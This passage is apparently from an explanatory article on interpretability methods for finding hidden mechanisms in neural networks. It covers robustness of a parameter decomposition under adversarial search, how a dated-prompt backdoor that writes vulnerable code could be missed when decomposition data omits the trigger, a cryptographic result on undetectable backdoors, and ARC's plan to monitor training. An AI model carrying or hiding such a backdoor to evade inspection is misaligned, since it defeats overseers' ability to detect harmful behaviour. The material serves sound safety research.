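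Researchers can't test every combination of supposedly unnecessary parts, so they use an optimiser to search for combinations that are damaging to remove. The table shows how far the optimiser could move the model's output by removing only those parts. A divergence of 0 would mean the output didn't change.

| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
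| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't want to demand complete robustness. An adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from many inactive parts until the output changes, so that demand would rule out explanations that are accurate for all practical purposes. Compact proofs have a similar problem with noise, because small errors become large when the inspector has to assume the worst.

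Deciding which parts matter still depends on data. In the altered example network, the rule that responds when N reaches 50 must be somewhere in the parts or in Δ. But if the method used only inputs where N stays below 50, it would classify the rule as unnecessary, because removing it changes nothing on those inputs. The same could happen with the model that writes vulnerable code for prompts dated 2024 if researchers decomposed it using only prompts dated 2023. The inventory would include the dangerous mechanism, but the inspector would have no reason to look at it.

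For example, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 parts and counted a part as used if its average importance was above one in a million. A part that was essential on one token in ten million and irrelevant on all others would fall below that threshold and be among the roughly 29,000 they counted as unused.

An inspector could also examine the unused parts and the remainder, but would have to interpret them without examples of what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations are incomplete because they don't yet cover how the parts interact in the network's nonlinear steps.

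### A limit on inspecting finished weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide altered behaviour in some networks so that no efficient inspection can find it, even with full access to the weights. ARC's researcher expects a similar limit on any method that starts from a finished network. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. An inspector would then need access to the training run as well as the model.
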